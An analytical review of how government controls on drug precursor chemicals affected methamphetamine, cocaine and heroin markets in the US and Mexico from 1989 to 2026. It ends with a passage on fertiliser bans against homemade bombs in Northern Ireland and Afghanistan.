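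In a passage quoted in *It's hard to change a market*, on Adam Shostack's blog, Dobkin and Nicosia credit the success to "a highly concentrated input supply market" and doubt that it would be easy to repeat for cocaine or heroin. That concentration explains the size of the shock better than its short duration. Pollack, in *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War*, suggests that suppliers have too many ways to recover, including new manufacturing processes. Suppliers here don't seem to have needed a new process, because pseudoephedrine tablets were still exempt and Mexican groups could still get powder abroad.

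The market also changed somewhat as it recovered. After 1995, Californian figures for people who snorted, swallowed or injected methamphetamine fell by 26% to 50% and were still lower nine years later. The figure for smoking fell by 43%, then rose by 40% around the time of the October 1996 rule. Researchers associate smoking with Mexican methamphetamine, so Mexican producers probably took over some of the trade that domestic producers lost.

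### Doubts about the time series

Reuter and Caulkins (2003) discussed Cunningham and Liu's 2003 hospital study in an *Addiction* editorial, *Does precursor regulation make a difference?* They accepted that precursor rules can affect the market, but they asked whether other evidence supported the study, which used only one indicator and had no comparison drug.

The effect of precursor controls is most open to doubt in 1989. That August, traffickers assassinated Colombia's leading presidential candidate, and the Colombian and US governments responded with a campaign against cocaine. President Bush renewed the war on drugs in September, and US drug arrests and seizures rose to record levels. Emergency-department cases involving cocaine then fell from 29,939 in the third quarter to 22,646 in the fourth. Heroin and marijuana cases also fell, by about a third over the following year. The fall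 in marijuana cases is the hardest to attribute to precursor controls, because marijuana needs no precursor.

The national emergency-department figures in the editorial allow a rough adjustment. After the 1989 rule, methamphetamine cases fell by 40% and cases involving other drugs by 25%. If methamphetamine cases would otherwise have fallen as much as the others, the rule accounts for a fall of only about 20%. The same calculation gives 35% for 1995 and 36% for 1997, when cases involving other drugs rose slightly. The 1989 figure may be too low, because the 1988 act also restricted chemicals used to make cocaine and heroin and could have reduced those cases too.

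Cunningham and Liu addressed part of the criticism in their 2005 arrest study by adding comparison drugs. Around the time of the 1989 rule, arrests for methamphetamine, heroin and cocaine fell, but marijuana arrests did not. The marijuana result is some evidence against a general decline in drug cases, although it conflicts with the emergency-department figures for that drug. In 1995 and 1997, only methamphetamine arrests fell.

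The editorial's other indicators gave mixed support for 1995. In San Diego, the share of male arrestees who tested positive for methamphetamine fell from 41% in 1994 to 29% in 1996, and national treatment admissions fell from 48,000 to 41,000 in 1996. But Reuter and Caulkins saw no increase in the national price in 1995, whereas Dobkin and Nicosia later found that the price in California had tripled. The two findings are compatible, because a four-month spike centred on the western states could easily disappear in a national quarterly series. Dobkin and Nicosia's study was close to the follow-up requested in the editorial, because it checked one event against several indicators.

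The evidence that the 1997 rule had an effect is less secure. In only one of the five cities with the highest rates did arrestees test positive less often afterwards. National treatment admissions did not fall, and the price rose by barely 10% for a single quarter. However, deaths involving methamphetamine fell by 23% in six cities, while deaths involving cocaine and heroin hardly changed. The size of the original result is also uncertain, because Reuter and Caulkins report a fall in hospital admissions of 38% to 61%, while Giommoni and colleagues report 25% to 77% from the same study.

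A later Californian study by Ponicki's team, separate from Cunningham's, estimated how much arrests fell after each of the three events. For 1995 it found a 52% fall, close to Cunningham and Liu's 51%. For 1989 it found an immediate fall of 21%, followed by a 48% reduction in the next year, so the two teams broadly agree on that event. For 1997 it found a fall of only 17%, with about 21% after a further year, against Cunningham and Liu's 60%. Reuter and Caulkins were probably right to suspect, in 2003, that the 1997 rule had a modest effect.

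Their explanation of how the rules reduced admissions was less convincing. Writing six years before the purity study appeared, they assumed that nothing in the rules would make each dose less harmful, so any fall had to come from fewer users or lower consumption. But when purity falls from 90% to 20%, a gram contains less than a quarter as much of the drug. Weaker doses may explain why admissions fell even though a national survey showed no drop in new users after any of the three rules.

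Another of their criticisms was that Cunningham and Liu estimated the height of the spike, whereas the benefit depends on the total effect over time. If each effect faded at a steady rate, the 50% fall in 1995, which lasted 18 months, prevented about four and a half months' worth of normal admissions. The 35% fall after the 1989 rule prevented about four months' worth if it faded over two years, as the editorial implies, or about six if it lasted three years, the longest duration in the 2025 review. By this measure, the smaller 1989 shock did about as much good as the 1995 one, relative to admissions at the time.

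The editorial also raised the burdens of regulation. Companies have to keep records every year, and patients may lose access to some medicines, but the benefits shrink as producers adapt. A rule that is worthwhile in its first year could therefore later do more harm than good. None of the later studies of the 1990s rules seems to have compared these burdens and benefits over time.

Dobkin and colleagues think the mid-1990s shortage was one of the two largest and most abrupt drug shortages in any developed country in 40 years, along with Australia's heroin shortage. Most enforcement reduces supply much less and may mainly affect the least addicted users, so the 1995 results may be a poor guide to what an ordinary precursor rule would achieve.

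### Small producers and Mexican imports

The October 1996 rule restricted medicines that combined ephedrine with other drugs, but large producers apparently didn't use these medicines much. They were probably buying pseudoephedrine products, given that methamphetamine purity fell when the exemption for those products ended a year later. DEA had proposed controls on some pseudoephedrine products in October 1995, but the exemption lasted two more years.

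The Methamphetamine Anti-Proliferation Act of 2000, which took effect in October 2001, reduced the amount of pseudoephedrine a customer could buy at once. This inconvenienced people making small batches from shop-bought medicine, but large producers didn't depend on shops. Treatment admissions and seizures did not fall, and one study found that purity rose by 9 percentage points and the price fell by $86, the opposite of what a shortage would produce. Rising imports from Mexico are the most likely explanation.

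States then targeted the remaining small producers. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states limited sales of cold medicines, and most of them required buyers to show identification. Because the laws took effect on different dates, Dobkin and colleagues could compare states that had acted with states that had not. This comparison is stronger than a single national time series, because a national event such as a new federal campaign would affect both groups. The laws reduced the number of laboratories by 36% and domestic production by about 25%. Price, arrests, and positive drug tests at workplaces and hospitals did not change.

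Freylejer and Orr (2023), whose results appear in the review by Giommoni and colleagues, estimate that the state laws raised the cost of producing methamphetamine in the United States by 114% to 190%. Imported methamphetamine rose from about 60% of the market to between 75% and 85% in areas near the Mexican border, and from 40% to between 60% and 75% in the areas farthest away. This made the laws' effect on prices 62% to 83% smaller than it would have been without imports. The laws therefore raised costs sharply for small American producers but had much less effect on the prices their customers paid, because producers in Mexico could still import pseudoephedrine in bulk until the Mexican government began to cut those imports in 2005.

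## Cocaine and heroin chemicals, 1989 to 2013

Cocaine and heroin both start from a plant, so their producers have fewer options than methamphetamine producers. *Chemical Controls* (2006), part of a US State Department report on drug control, makes the same contrast with synthetic drugs, which need no plant material and can be made in a crude laboratory anywhere. A cocaine producer who loses an essential chemical has to find another seller, use a close substitute or accept a worse product. After two US rules, supply seems to have stayed low for longer than it did in the methamphetamine shortage of 1995. Heroin took two to five years to recover from a 1989 rule, and cocaine had hardly recovered more than four years after a 2006 rule. However, the evidence that the rules caused these shortages is weaker than for methamphetamine.

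### The 1989 act

The Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act, which restricted bulk ephedrine, put the same duties on suppliers of potassium permanganate and acetic anhydride, the main essential chemicals for cocaine and heroin. Cunningham's team used monthly US data to estimate the effects of this act and four later rules. The table gives their results as Giommoni and colleagues compiled them.

| Start date | What the rule restricted | Drug | Price | Purity | Seizures |
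|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1989 | Acetic anhydride | Heroin | +93% | −40% | −27% |
| Late 1989 | Potassium permanganate and some solvents | Cocaine | +36% | −4% | −28% |
| October 1992 | Two acids | Cocaine | No clear change | No clear change | −29% |
| May 1995 | One more solvent | Cocaine | +25% | No clear change | No clear change |
| January 2005 | Mixtures containing acetic anhydride | Heroin | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
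| December 2006 | Sodium permanganate | Cocaine | +100% | −35% | −22% |

The cocaine market recovered from the 1989 act within one to two years, faster than the heroin market. Most heroin in the United States came from Mexico and Southeast Asia at the time, so the team suggests that the act reduced production there.

The heroin estimates use no comparison drug, which is a serious weakness because the US government was stepping up enforcement against drugs in general in 1989. The cocaine study did use comparison drugs. Methamphetamine and heroin prices rose at the same time as cocaine prices, while marijuana prices did not. The act could have produced this pattern, because it restricted chemicals for the three drugs whose prices rose, but so could a crackdown that concentrated on hard drugs. The evidence that the act affected cocaine is weaker still, because cocaine's purity hardly changed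 and Colombia had just begun a campaign against cocaine traffickers.

### What the 2006 rule covered

The 2006 rule restricted sodium permanganate, as the title of DEA's *Control of Sodium Permanganate as a List II Chemical* (2006) shows. It took effect on 18 December 2006, whereas potassium permanganate had been on DEA's list since March 1989. Some accounts say the rule restricted potassium permanganate, probably because of what must be a slip in the abstract of the cocaine study by Cunningham's team, which names sodium permanganate when describing the design but "potassium permanganate" when giving the results.

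Sodium permanganate can directly replace potassium permanganate in cocaine production. By the early 2000s, 22 countries were cooperating to monitor shipments of the potassium compound. The world's largest manufacturer of potassium permanganate, an American company, then told the DEA that it was converting its production to sodium permanganate, which has advantages for many industrial users. US output and exports of sodium permanganate surged. Cunningham's team argues that the government's rule restricting sodium permanganate had such a strong effect because it closed off a direct substitute just as trade in it was growing. Cocaine prices fit this account fairly well. They fell by 40% between 2000 and 2006, as the substitute became easier to get, and rose after the restriction.

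There is little direct evidence that cocaine producers had come to depend on sodium permanganate. DEA's rule cites Colombian seizures of 1,400 kg in 1997, 236 kg in 1998 and 404 kg in 1999. All came before the surge in exports, and DEA gave no later figures.

The rule was also mild. Giommoni's list of regulations includes a duty on distributors to register with DEA, but according to the rule itself, they did not have to. DEA expected suppliers' ordinary business records to be enough. Germany and China also had manufacturers, so a foreign buyer could have avoided US paperwork by buying there.

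A mild rule could still have had a large effect because the United States had only one manufacturer, and that company supported the control. Supply was similarly concentrated in 1995, when a few companies supplied much of the methamphetamine trade. Exporters had to notify DEA of large shipments, which gave officials a chance to stop suspicious ones. The manufacturer's conversion may also have made potassium permanganate scarcer. If so, traffickers lost part of their supply of both chemicals at about the same time, and the rule caused only one of the losses.

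### How large the cocaine shortage was

Cocaine price, purity and seizures had shown almost no recovery by April 2011, when the data from Cunningham's team ended. But the three indicators overlap, because the team adjusted both price and seizures for purity. If purity falls by 35% and a gram of street cocaine costs the same as before, the price of a pure gram rises by 54%. The street price therefore had to rise by only about 30% for the adjusted price to double. The fall in seizures depends even more on purity. If the amount of pure cocaine seized fell by 22% while purity fell by 35%, police seized roughly 20% more powder than before. These figures are approximate because averages don't multiply exactly. The team mainly found a large fall in purity and a moderate rise in the street price.

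Other estimates of the price rise are smaller. DEA's *Cocaine Price/Purity Analysis of STRIDE Data*, based on 11,586 purchases, dates the rise from December 2006. A companion analysis, *Methamphetamine Price/Purity Analysis of STRIDE Data*, puts it at 24% between January and June 2007, with an 11% fall in purity. *Uncle Sam's Cocaine Nosedive* (Kilmer, 2016) reports that the purity-adjusted retail price rose by more than 40% from 2006 to 2010. The price had fallen by 40% in the six years before 2006, so a rise of this size would have left cocaine cheaper than in 2000.

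Later studies looked at drug use and hospital stays, which do not depend on the purity of seized cocaine. Cunningham's team found that the number of Americans who had used cocaine in the past year fell by 32% after the rule, and the number who had used it in the past month fell by 29%. *Regulating Availability of Cocaine and Meth Ingredients Helped Reduce Drug Use* puts the past-year drop at 1.9 million users. Cocaine use showed little sign of recovery after eight years. The numbers of heroin and marijuana users did not change.

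Chris Delcher's team, separate from Cunningham's, studied cocaine-related hospital stays among new mothers and newborns. *Supply-Side Disruption in Cocaine Production Associated With Cocaine-Related Maternal and Child Health* (2017) uses monthly counts from 2002 to 2013 and accounts for the trend before the rule. Stays fell almost immediately after the rule, by 221 for mothers and 128 for newborns, according to the University of Florida's *Federal Law Regulating a Chemical Needed to Make Cocaine Helps Protect Mothers* (2017). The study had no comparison drug.

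RAND, an American research institute, estimated that total US consumption of pure cocaine fell by about half between 2006 and 2010. Together, these figures leave little doubt that the decline was real and lasted for years. They are much weaker evidence of its cause, because any long shortage would have reduced use and hospital stays.

### Other explanations for the shortage

Cunningham's team tried to exclude other causes by comparing cocaine with other drugs and by repeating the test on four cocaine rules. Heroin and marijuana did not change after the 2006 rule, and the team attributed the changes in methamphetamine to separate controls on its precursors. The two permanganate rules had clearer effects than the two rules on less important chemicals, as one would expect if the chemicals mattered. But both permanganate rules came at about the same time as a new Colombian effort against cocaine,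 so the repeated tests do not show whether the rules or that effort caused the effects.

In 2006 that effort was Defence Minister Santos's campaign against shipments and laboratories. Seizures are a strong rival explanation because they can remove cocaine already on its way to the United States, and so reduce street supply quickly.

Coca eradication is a weaker explanation for the start of the shortage. Colombia relied mainly on aerial spraying from 2000 to 2007 and then moved to manual eradication, according to a 2026 brief from the Quincy Institute. Spraying reduced the area under coca, but growers adapted and cocaine production did not fall much. Cocaine takes 18 to 24 months to get from harvest to American streets, so manual eradication that began in 2007 can't have caused a shortage there in the first months of that year, though it could have helped prolong it.

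The same delay is a problem for the permanganate rule, though a slightly smaller one, since producers use the chemical after the harvest. A loss of supply in March 2005, when DEA proposed the rule, would fit the delay well, but exporters would have had to cut their sales more than a year and a half before the rule applied to them. The first price figures help the team's case a little. Prices rose 24% in six months and eventually doubled, which suggests that the shortage built up gradually, as it would if producers were running out of a chemical.

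Conflict in Mexico fits the timing best. President Felipe Calderón sent soldiers against the country's trafficking groups in December 2006, the month the rule took effect. In the first half of 2007, the US price of methamphetamine, much of which also came through Mexico, rose by 37%, from $141.72 to $194.25 per pure gram. DEA noted that cocaine and methamphetamine were following the same trend. But Mexico was also restricting pseudoephedrine, which could explain the rise in methamphetamine's price without any disruption to smuggling. Heroin and marijuana also crossed the Mexican border, and their stability counts against a general disruption. Fighting could still have affected cocaine more, because traffickers had to bring it into Mexico from South America before moving it north.

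Lower demand in the United States can't be the main explanation, because it would have reduced the price. Rising demand in other countries could have raised the price by drawing cocaine away from American buyers. Kilmer considers twelve explanations and reports no consensus. He suggests that the rule, eradication, seizures, instability in Mexico and foreign demand may have combined to cause the decline, with a larger effect together than they would have had separately.

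Jonathan Caulkins, an American drug policy researcher, wrote in 2015 that the cocaine study was either the most significant drug policy paper of the century or wrong. More likely, the rule contributed to the shortage but caused only part of it. The rule's supporters have a plausible mechanism. In The World's *Colombia's Latest Tack Against Drug Production* (2013), the head of DEA's Andean division said that chemicals were the largest cost of making cocaine, and that laboratories closed for a time because they ran out of chemicals, not coca. He was defending his own agency's campaign, but he was well placed to know.

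### Cocaine supply since the shortage

Cocaine production later grew far beyond its earlier level, although sodium permanganate stayed on the US list. Colombia produced 1,120 tons in 2018, according to Felbab-Brown (2020). EUDA, the EU's drugs agency, reports that Colombia's estimated output was 233% higher in 2020 than in 2014 and that producers were becoming more efficient. Production has kept growing since, and *The new drug world* (Eligh, 2026) refers to a recent surge.

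Cocaine producers do not seem to have given up potassium permanganate, which EUDA still describes as essential to production. According to the Ecologic Institute, Colombia accounted for 80% of the world's seizures of the chemical between 2007 and 2012, and traffickers were diverting it from legal trade. So producers probably responded mainly by going back to permanganate and obtaining it illegally.

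American cocaine use also recovered. *Age of Onset and Its Related Factors in Cocaine or Methamphetamine Use*, which uses a national health survey, puts past-month cocaine use among adults at 1.2% in 2005–06 and 1.8% in 2017–18. The researchers found no statistically significant trend, but their test assumed a straight line and would miss a fall followed by a recovery. Use rose by 57% between the last two survey rounds, so in 2015–16 it was about the same as before the rule.

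If the 2006 rule caused the shortage, the switching lag was around eight or nine years, several times longer than for methamphetamine in the 1990s. But if seizures and conflict caused most of the shortage, the recovery may only show that those pressures eased, and the switching lag could have been much shorter.

### The 2005 rule on acetic anhydride mixtures

The 1989 act covered acetic anhydride but exempted products that combined it with other chemicals. DEA ended this exemption on 14 January 2005, and Cunningham's team found no change in heroin prices, purity or seizures. The likely reason is that few commercial mixtures contained acetic anhydride at the time. The team suggests that the rule may have prevented producers from turning to mixtures later, which is possible but hard to test.

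This rule and the sodium permanganate rule each extended the 1989 act to an alternative that it had left out. But trade in sodium permanganate was growing quickly when DEA restricted it, whereas hardly anyone was selling the mixtures. The team found no effect in 2005, which also makes its other results somewhat more credible, because its method does not find a shortage after every rule.

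## Mexico's ephedrine ban and the return of P2P methamphetamine, 2005 to 2026

Mexico began to limit imports of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in 2005 and banned them in 2008. Methamphetamine producers went back to P2P, a precursor that American producers had largely given up after the US government restricted it in 1980. The American market was recovering by 2009, and by late 2011 P2P accounted for most of the methamphetamine that the DEA profiled. The first P2P product was weaker than the ephedrine kind, and for a time far fewer people in Mexico and Texas entered treatment. The switch set producers back for years, but they later closed the gap in strength.

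### Controls on both sides of the border

The Mexican government restricted imports in bulk. In the United States, the states and Congress restricted what a customer could buy in a pharmacy.

| Year | Mexico | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | | States begin to limit sales of cold medicines |
| 2005 | Limits on imports of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine begin | |
| 2006 | | Oregon requires a prescription (July); federal limits on retail sales take effect (September) |
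| 2007 | The authorities close a company suspected of diversion; the government announces an import ban | |
| 2008 | The import ban takes effect | |
| 2009 | Deadline for ending all use of both chemicals | By December, 45 states have rules that go beyond the federal ones |
| 2010 | | Mississippi requires a prescription (July) |

The authorities suspected the company they closed in 2007 of illegally importing more than 60 tons of pseudoephedrine, according to Medical Xpress' *Drug control efforts in Mexico reduce methamphetamine treatment admissions* (2010). The company's head fled Mexico, and police eventually arrested him in the United States.

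Mexico's controls affected American users more than US controls did, because Mexico was already their main source of methamphetamine. According to the US Department of Justice's *Drug Availability in the United States*, American supply fell in 2007 and rose again from 2008, following Mexican production.

### How long the switch took

Mexican methamphetamine production fell in 2007 and early 2008. The American price peaked in 2007, and seizures dropped that year. By late 2008 traffickers had adapted, according to the US Department of Justice. They smuggled ephedrine and pseudoephedrine from Asia through new transit countries, bought related chemicals that Mexico did not yet regulate, and made more methamphetamine from P2P. From mid-2008 through 2009 the price fell, purity rose and seizures increased.

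P2P became dominant somewhat later. A 2012 Associated Press story, carried by the Lincoln Daily News, quotes a DEA spokesman who put P2P's share of profiled American samples at 85% in the third quarter of 2011, up from 50% a little over a year earlier. The share was 69% in the last quarter of 2010. Supply was therefore recovering at least a year before P2P passed 50%, which suggests that smuggled ephedrine and unregulated chemicals accounted for much of the recovery in 2008 and 2009.

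Supply took three to four years to recover after the first import limits in 2005, and P2P methamphetamine took about five years to make up half of the samples. If the count starts at the 2008 ban instead, the lags are about one year and two years. The earlier starting point seems fairer because the shortage began before the ban. Producers also had warning, because the government announced the ban in 2007.

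P2P's share probably rose partly because P2P production was growing, not only because ephedrine production was shrinking. P2P producers were buying large quantities of chemicals. In 2011 Mexican authorities found nearly 500 tons of precursor chemicals and 3.4 tons of methamphetamine in two raids in the state of Querétaro. In December 2011 and January 2012 they seized nearly 900 tons of precursors at Mexican ports, almost all of it on its way to Guatemala. Guatemala seized about 1,600 tons in 2011, four times as much as in 2010. Seizures depend partly on enforcement effort, but these quantities are too large to have come from a small trade.

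Mexico's ban explains the return to P2P much better than the US federal limits on cold medicines do. DEA's forensics chief told the US Sentencing Commission that those limits, together with enforcement, pushed producers back to P2P (Oulton 2025, *Statement of Scott Oulton*). But large Mexican laboratories did not depend on American pharmacies, and P2P's share was still climbing steeply four years after the federal limits took effect.

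### What the American limits on cold medicines did

The American laws reduced the number of small laboratories. Seizures of methamphetamine laboratories fell by 43%, from 10,212 in 2003 to 5,846 in 2005, according to the US Department of Justice's *National Methamphetamine Threat Assessment 2007*. But Dobkin and colleagues found no change in price or in positive drug tests after the state laws took effect.

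As Mexican supply fell in 2007 and 2008, American users and dealers again began to make more of their own methamphetamine in small laboratories. They got around the purchase limits by organising groups of people who each bought a legal amount. Laboratory seizures were higher in 2009 than in 2008, even though Mexican production was rising again by then. So Mexico's control, while it was working, undid some of what the American laws had achieved.

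Oregon went further before this comeback, and Mississippi after it, by requiring a prescription for ephedrine and pseudoephedrine products. Two teams, each led by a different Cunningham, evaluated the results. In *Changing over-the-counter ephedrine and pseudoephedrine products to prescription only*, Cunningham, Callaghan and colleagues (2012), the team behind most of the precursor studies, found no significant effect in Oregon, where laboratory seizures had already reached a low months before the rule. In Mississippi, which still had many laboratories, monthly seizures fell by about 29, or 50%, while nearby states had no comparable decline.

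The economists Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (2015) used a different method for Mississippi in *Is Mississippi's prescription-only precursor control law a prescription to decrease the production*. They built a comparison state from a mix of other places, mainly Tennessee, the District of Columbia, Missouri and Kentucky, weighted to resemble Mississippi before the law. In the two years after the law, police seized 766 small laboratories in Mississippi, 77% fewer than the 3,403 in the comparison state. To check that the method wasn't producing the gap by itself, the economists repeated the analysis for each of the other places as if it had passed the law. None had as large a fall relative to its own comparison.

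The two estimates for Mississippi probably differ because the 50% is a fall from the state's own earlier level, while the 77% is the gap from where it would have been if it had changed as similar states did. The economists also counted only laboratories that could make less than two ounces at a time, which are the ones a pharmacy rule should affect most.

Scott Cunningham and colleagues found no effect of Mississippi's law on the price of methamphetamine, but prices there had varied a good deal before the law, so they could have missed a modest rise. They could not measure use, because the state's treatment records were incomplete and Mississippi did not contribute to the national hospital data. Still, their result agrees with the earlier one for the state laws of 2004 to 2006, and both make sense if small laboratories supplied only a small part of the market.

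Methamphetamine production in the United States has since almost disappeared. DEA (2024) reports 60 laboratory seizures in 2023, compared with 23,700 in 2004. The 2004 figure is more than double the Justice Department's count for 2003, so it probably includes dump sites and abandoned equipment. The decline is enormous under any definition, and it continued the next year, with Oulton reporting 34 seizures for 2024. He attributes the decline partly to precursor rules and partly to competition from Mexican laboratories, which American producers could not match on quantity or quality.

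### The weaker product

A drug's purity is the share of a sample that consists of the drug, while its potency depends on how much a person needs to take to feel an effect. Methamphetamine made from P2P can be nearly pure but still weak, because much of it can be the less potent l-form. According to Oulton, when P2P was the usual precursor in the 1980s, producers had no practical way to separate the l-form from the stronger form, so their customers got a weaker drug.

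In *Mexico's precursor chemical controls*, Cunningham, Maxwell and colleagues (2013) tested whether this happened again. They took monthly counts of the methamphetamine samples in DEA's database from January 2000 to April 2011 and sorted them by type. Samples with an unequal mixture of the two forms rose sharply in number as Mexico's controls came in, from about 4% of the total before the controls to about 37% in 2010. Samples of the strong form dropped sharply, then partly recovered in the western states but hardly at all in the centre and south. Counts for heroin, cocaine and marijuana were generally steady, so changes in police activity or in what DEA tested are unlikely to explain these shifts.

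Samples with exactly equal parts of the two forms increased only slightly, although P2P by itself yields that mixture. Some producers may already have been removing part of the weak form by 2010, or dealers may have been blending P2P methamphetamine with the ephedrine kind. P2P's share of profiled samples in the second half of 2010 was also well above 37%. The two figures come from different sets of samples and don't cover quite the same months, but such a gap would be expected if some P2P methamphetamine was already strong enough to pass as the ephedrine kind.

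### Treatment admissions in Mexico and Texas

James Cunningham's team had earlier studied treatment admissions. Voluntary methamphetamine admissions in Mexico fell by 12% after the 2005 import limits and by 56% after the authorities closed the company in 2007. Texas had similar reductions both times. Admissions for cocaine, heroin and alcohol did not change, Medical Xpress reports. The study ended too soon after the 2008 ban took effect to judge it, though Mexican admissions showed signs of declining further in the ban's first few months.

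The largest fall therefore came from closing one supplier rather than from a general rule, much as in the United States in 1995. The effects of the two can't be separated completely, because import limits make each remaining source more important. A company that brought in 60 tons illegally would have mattered less in a country where anyone could still import the chemical legally.

A weaker drug may explain the small drop after 2005 but probably isn't enough to explain a drop of 56%. The American price of methamphetamine also rose sharply in early 2007, so the drug was scarce as well as weaker.

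The Mexican figures don't fit well with the obvious rival explanation, President Calderón's campaign against trafficking groups, which began in December 2006. If soldiers had mainly disrupted smuggling into the United States, more methamphetamine should have stayed in Mexico, and admissions there should have held steady or risen. Instead, admissions fell in both countries, which suggests a problem in production. The campaign could also have closed laboratories, but cocaine and heroin admissions didn't change, which makes it harder to attribute most of the fall to the campaign.

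### How producers closed the gap in strength

P2P methamphetamine is now as strong as methamphetamine made from ephedrine ever was. DEA's *CY 2023 Annual Methamphetamine Report* gives an average purity of 95.5% for the 706 American samples that its chemists profiled, 98.4% of which came from P2P. Potency matched purity, so virtually none of the weak form was left. In DEA's *CY 2024 Annual Methamphetamine Report*, average purity was about 95%, potency again matched it, and 97.9% of 486 samples came from P2P.

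DEA warns that the profiled samples are not representative of all federal seizures. This hardly matters for purity, because DEA's regional laboratories found an average of 94.9% in 2023 across a much larger number of crystalline samples. It matters more for the P2P share, but that share is so high that the selection would have to be very skewed to change the conclusion. Chemists could not classify most of the few remaining samples in 2023, so there is little sign of ephedrine even there.

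Oulton contrasts today's purity with an average of 37% in DEA's crystalline seizures of the early 1990s. That comparison makes the improvement look larger than it was, at least in California, where Dobkin and Nicosia put purity at 90% just before the 1995 shortage. Potency changed most between the two periods of P2P production.

Exactly when the gap closed is unclear. The weaker types were still common when James Cunningham's data ended in April 2011. DEA's *2019 National Drug Threat Assessment* reports that by the end of 2017, retail methamphetamine was inexpensive and highly potent, with an average purity above 90%. Counting from the first import limits, the gap lasted at least six years and perhaps as many as twelve. Measuring the switching lag only by price and purity in 2009 would have missed most of that time.

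Producers using P2P still have to add several stages of work that the ephedrine route does not need to turn their product into the strong form. Large organisations can spread the cost of this work over a huge output. The Lincoln Daily News describes a laboratory in Sinaloa with an elevator, ventilation and sleeping quarters, at the end of a tunnel nearly 100 feet long. In February 2012, soldiers in western Mexico seized 15 tons of methamphetamine in one place. A producer working at that scale can afford to solve a technical problem that small American producers of the 1980s did not solve. The extra work seems to add little to the price users pay.

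The health gains, including the low treatment admissions of 2007, have not lasted either. In Mexico, the number of people entering treatment for methamphetamine has grown in recent years, although UNODC's *Methamphetamine harm in North America* finds possible signs that it is levelling off. In the United States and Canada, harm has stabilised at a high level. This does not prove that the control had stopped working, since demand may have grown for other reasons.

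### A partial return to ephedrine after 2022

Producers outside North America have recently moved in the opposite direction. UNODC's *Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories*, part of the UN's 2026 drug report, says they relied increasingly on P2P chemicals between 2014 and 2021. Some of those chemicals, including disguised ones, then came under international control. After 2022 traffickers in some countries seem to have gone back mainly to ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which made up about two thirds of all methamphetamine precursors seized in 2024.

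The two-thirds figure is global, and the regions differ a great deal. P2P chemicals still dominate in Mexico and in Europe, where the Netherlands and Belgium account for most of the production for export. Ephedrine and pseudoephedrine are the usual precursors in East and South-East Asia and in Africa. Afghan producers had relied on ephedra, a local plant that contains ephedrine, but have begun to shift towards the manufactured chemicals.

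Some of the apparent return to ephedrine could come from changes in where police seize precursors. If Mexico seizes fewer P2P chemicals one year and Asian countries seize the same amount of ephedrine as before, ephedrine's share of the world total rises without any producer changing route. These shares are also calculated from small quantities. Between 2014 and 2024, the quantity of methamphetamine precursors seized fell by 85%, while seizures of the drug tripled. UNODC attributes the mismatch to larger-scale production, moves to countries with weaker controls, and changes in how governments report.

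The American supply shows no sign of a return to ephedrine. P2P's share of DEA's samples stayed at about 98% in 2023 and 2024, and purity across the country remained near 95% from 2021 to 2024, according to UNODC. New international controls on P2P chemicals evidently have not cut Mexican producers off from them. Precursor shipments are still very large. In November 2026 the US embassy in Mexico reported that authorities had seized more than 300 tons of Chinese precursors bound for Sinaloa cartel laboratories (Vázquez 2026, *Embajada de Estados Unidos reporta decomiso de 300 toneladas de precursores químicos*). The cartel also makes fentanyl, so it is unclear how much was meant for methamphetamine.

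Where producers really have gone back to ephedrine, they are responding to the relative difficulty of the two routes. Ephedrine leads directly to the strong form of the drug, so it is still more convenient for anyone who can get it. If a country relaxes its ephedrine controls because producers have moved to P2P, they may move back.

### Were the gains worth the burden on patients?

Blemings and Scott Cunningham (2024) review the research on precursor controls in *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control*. They think the controls were probably cost-effective at first. Producers then adjusted, which weakened the effect, while people with colds, who had no comparable way to adjust, still faced the same restrictions. The net benefit of the early years may therefore have shrunk as the costs kept accumulating.

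New Zealand's experience was similar. *Pseudoregulation*, an opinion piece from the think tank the New Zealand Initiative, argues that restricting cold medicine had at most a small, temporary effect on methamphetamine supply. The price of methamphetamine fell by more than 40% from its 2009 level while prices in general rose by 38%, a fall of at least 57% after inflation. Such a large fall is hard to reconcile with a lasting shortage. It does not show what the price would have been with cold medicine freely on sale, but the restriction would need to have made a very large difference to look like a success.

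The argument is persuasive about pharmacy rules but less so about precursor control as a whole, because most of the measured benefit and most of the burden on American patients came from different laws. Admissions fell and the product became weaker after Mexico controlled imports and one company was closed. The American retail limits inconvenienced cold sufferers and removed small laboratories, but had little visible effect on the wider market. Even if the retail limits did more harm than good, Mexico may still have been right to restrict bulk imports, though Mexican patients also lost access to a medicine.

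Even a temporary drop in the strength of a widely used drug, lasting six to twelve years, could have spared many people from dependence, and those people keep the benefit after producers catch up. Nobody appears to have estimated that gain and compared it with the burden on patients, so the claim that the burden now exceeds the benefits is plausible but untested.

The retail limits have also meant thousands fewer home laboratories, which can burn down houses or poison the children in them. This is a benefit even if every user buys Mexican methamphetamine instead, though the drug's price doesn't reflect it. The benefit has probably shrunk too, since Mexican methamphetamine is so cheap and strong that there is little reason to make the drug at home. But home production rose when Mexican supply fell in 2007 and 2008, and it could rise again in another shortage if cold medicine were easy to buy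 in quantity.

Legislators can end these burdens by changing the rules. A state could relax its prescription requirement, keep the federal purchase limits and see whether laboratories return. Mississippi's experience suggests that any effect on laboratories would appear within months, so the state could notice and reverse a mistake fairly quickly.

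## Fertiliser bans and homemade bombs, from Northern Ireland to Afghanistan

Fertiliser is harder to restrict than a pharmaceutical powder because farmers need it by the ton and can buy it almost anywhere. Drug producers also have to recover the cost of a scarcer ingredient from sales, whereas insurgent groups don't sell their bombs and can keep making them at almost any price they can afford.

In the early 1970s, Northern Ireland's authorities restricted ammonium nitrate fertiliser, which the Provisional IRA was using in bombs. Farmers could still buy calcium ammonium nitrate, a related fertiliser that seemed harder to misuse. The IRA learned to use it anyway and was still doing so in the 1990s. Bombings fell after 1972, but the army launched a major operation that summer and the IRA later called a ceasefire, so the fall is poor evidence that the restriction worked. A generation later, calcium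 ammonium nitrate became the main precursor problem in Afghanistan.

### The Afghan decree

In January 2010 President Hamid Karzai banned the use, production, storage, purchase and sale of ammonium nitrate. Farmers had a month to hand in their stocks or face prosecution, according to the news agency AP. AFP's *80 pct of bombs in Afghan war 'made from banned fertiliser'* (2010) dates the ban to December 2009. But GAO's *Combating Terrorism* (2012), a report by the US Congress's audit office, dates the decree to 2010, and AP covered it as that day's news.

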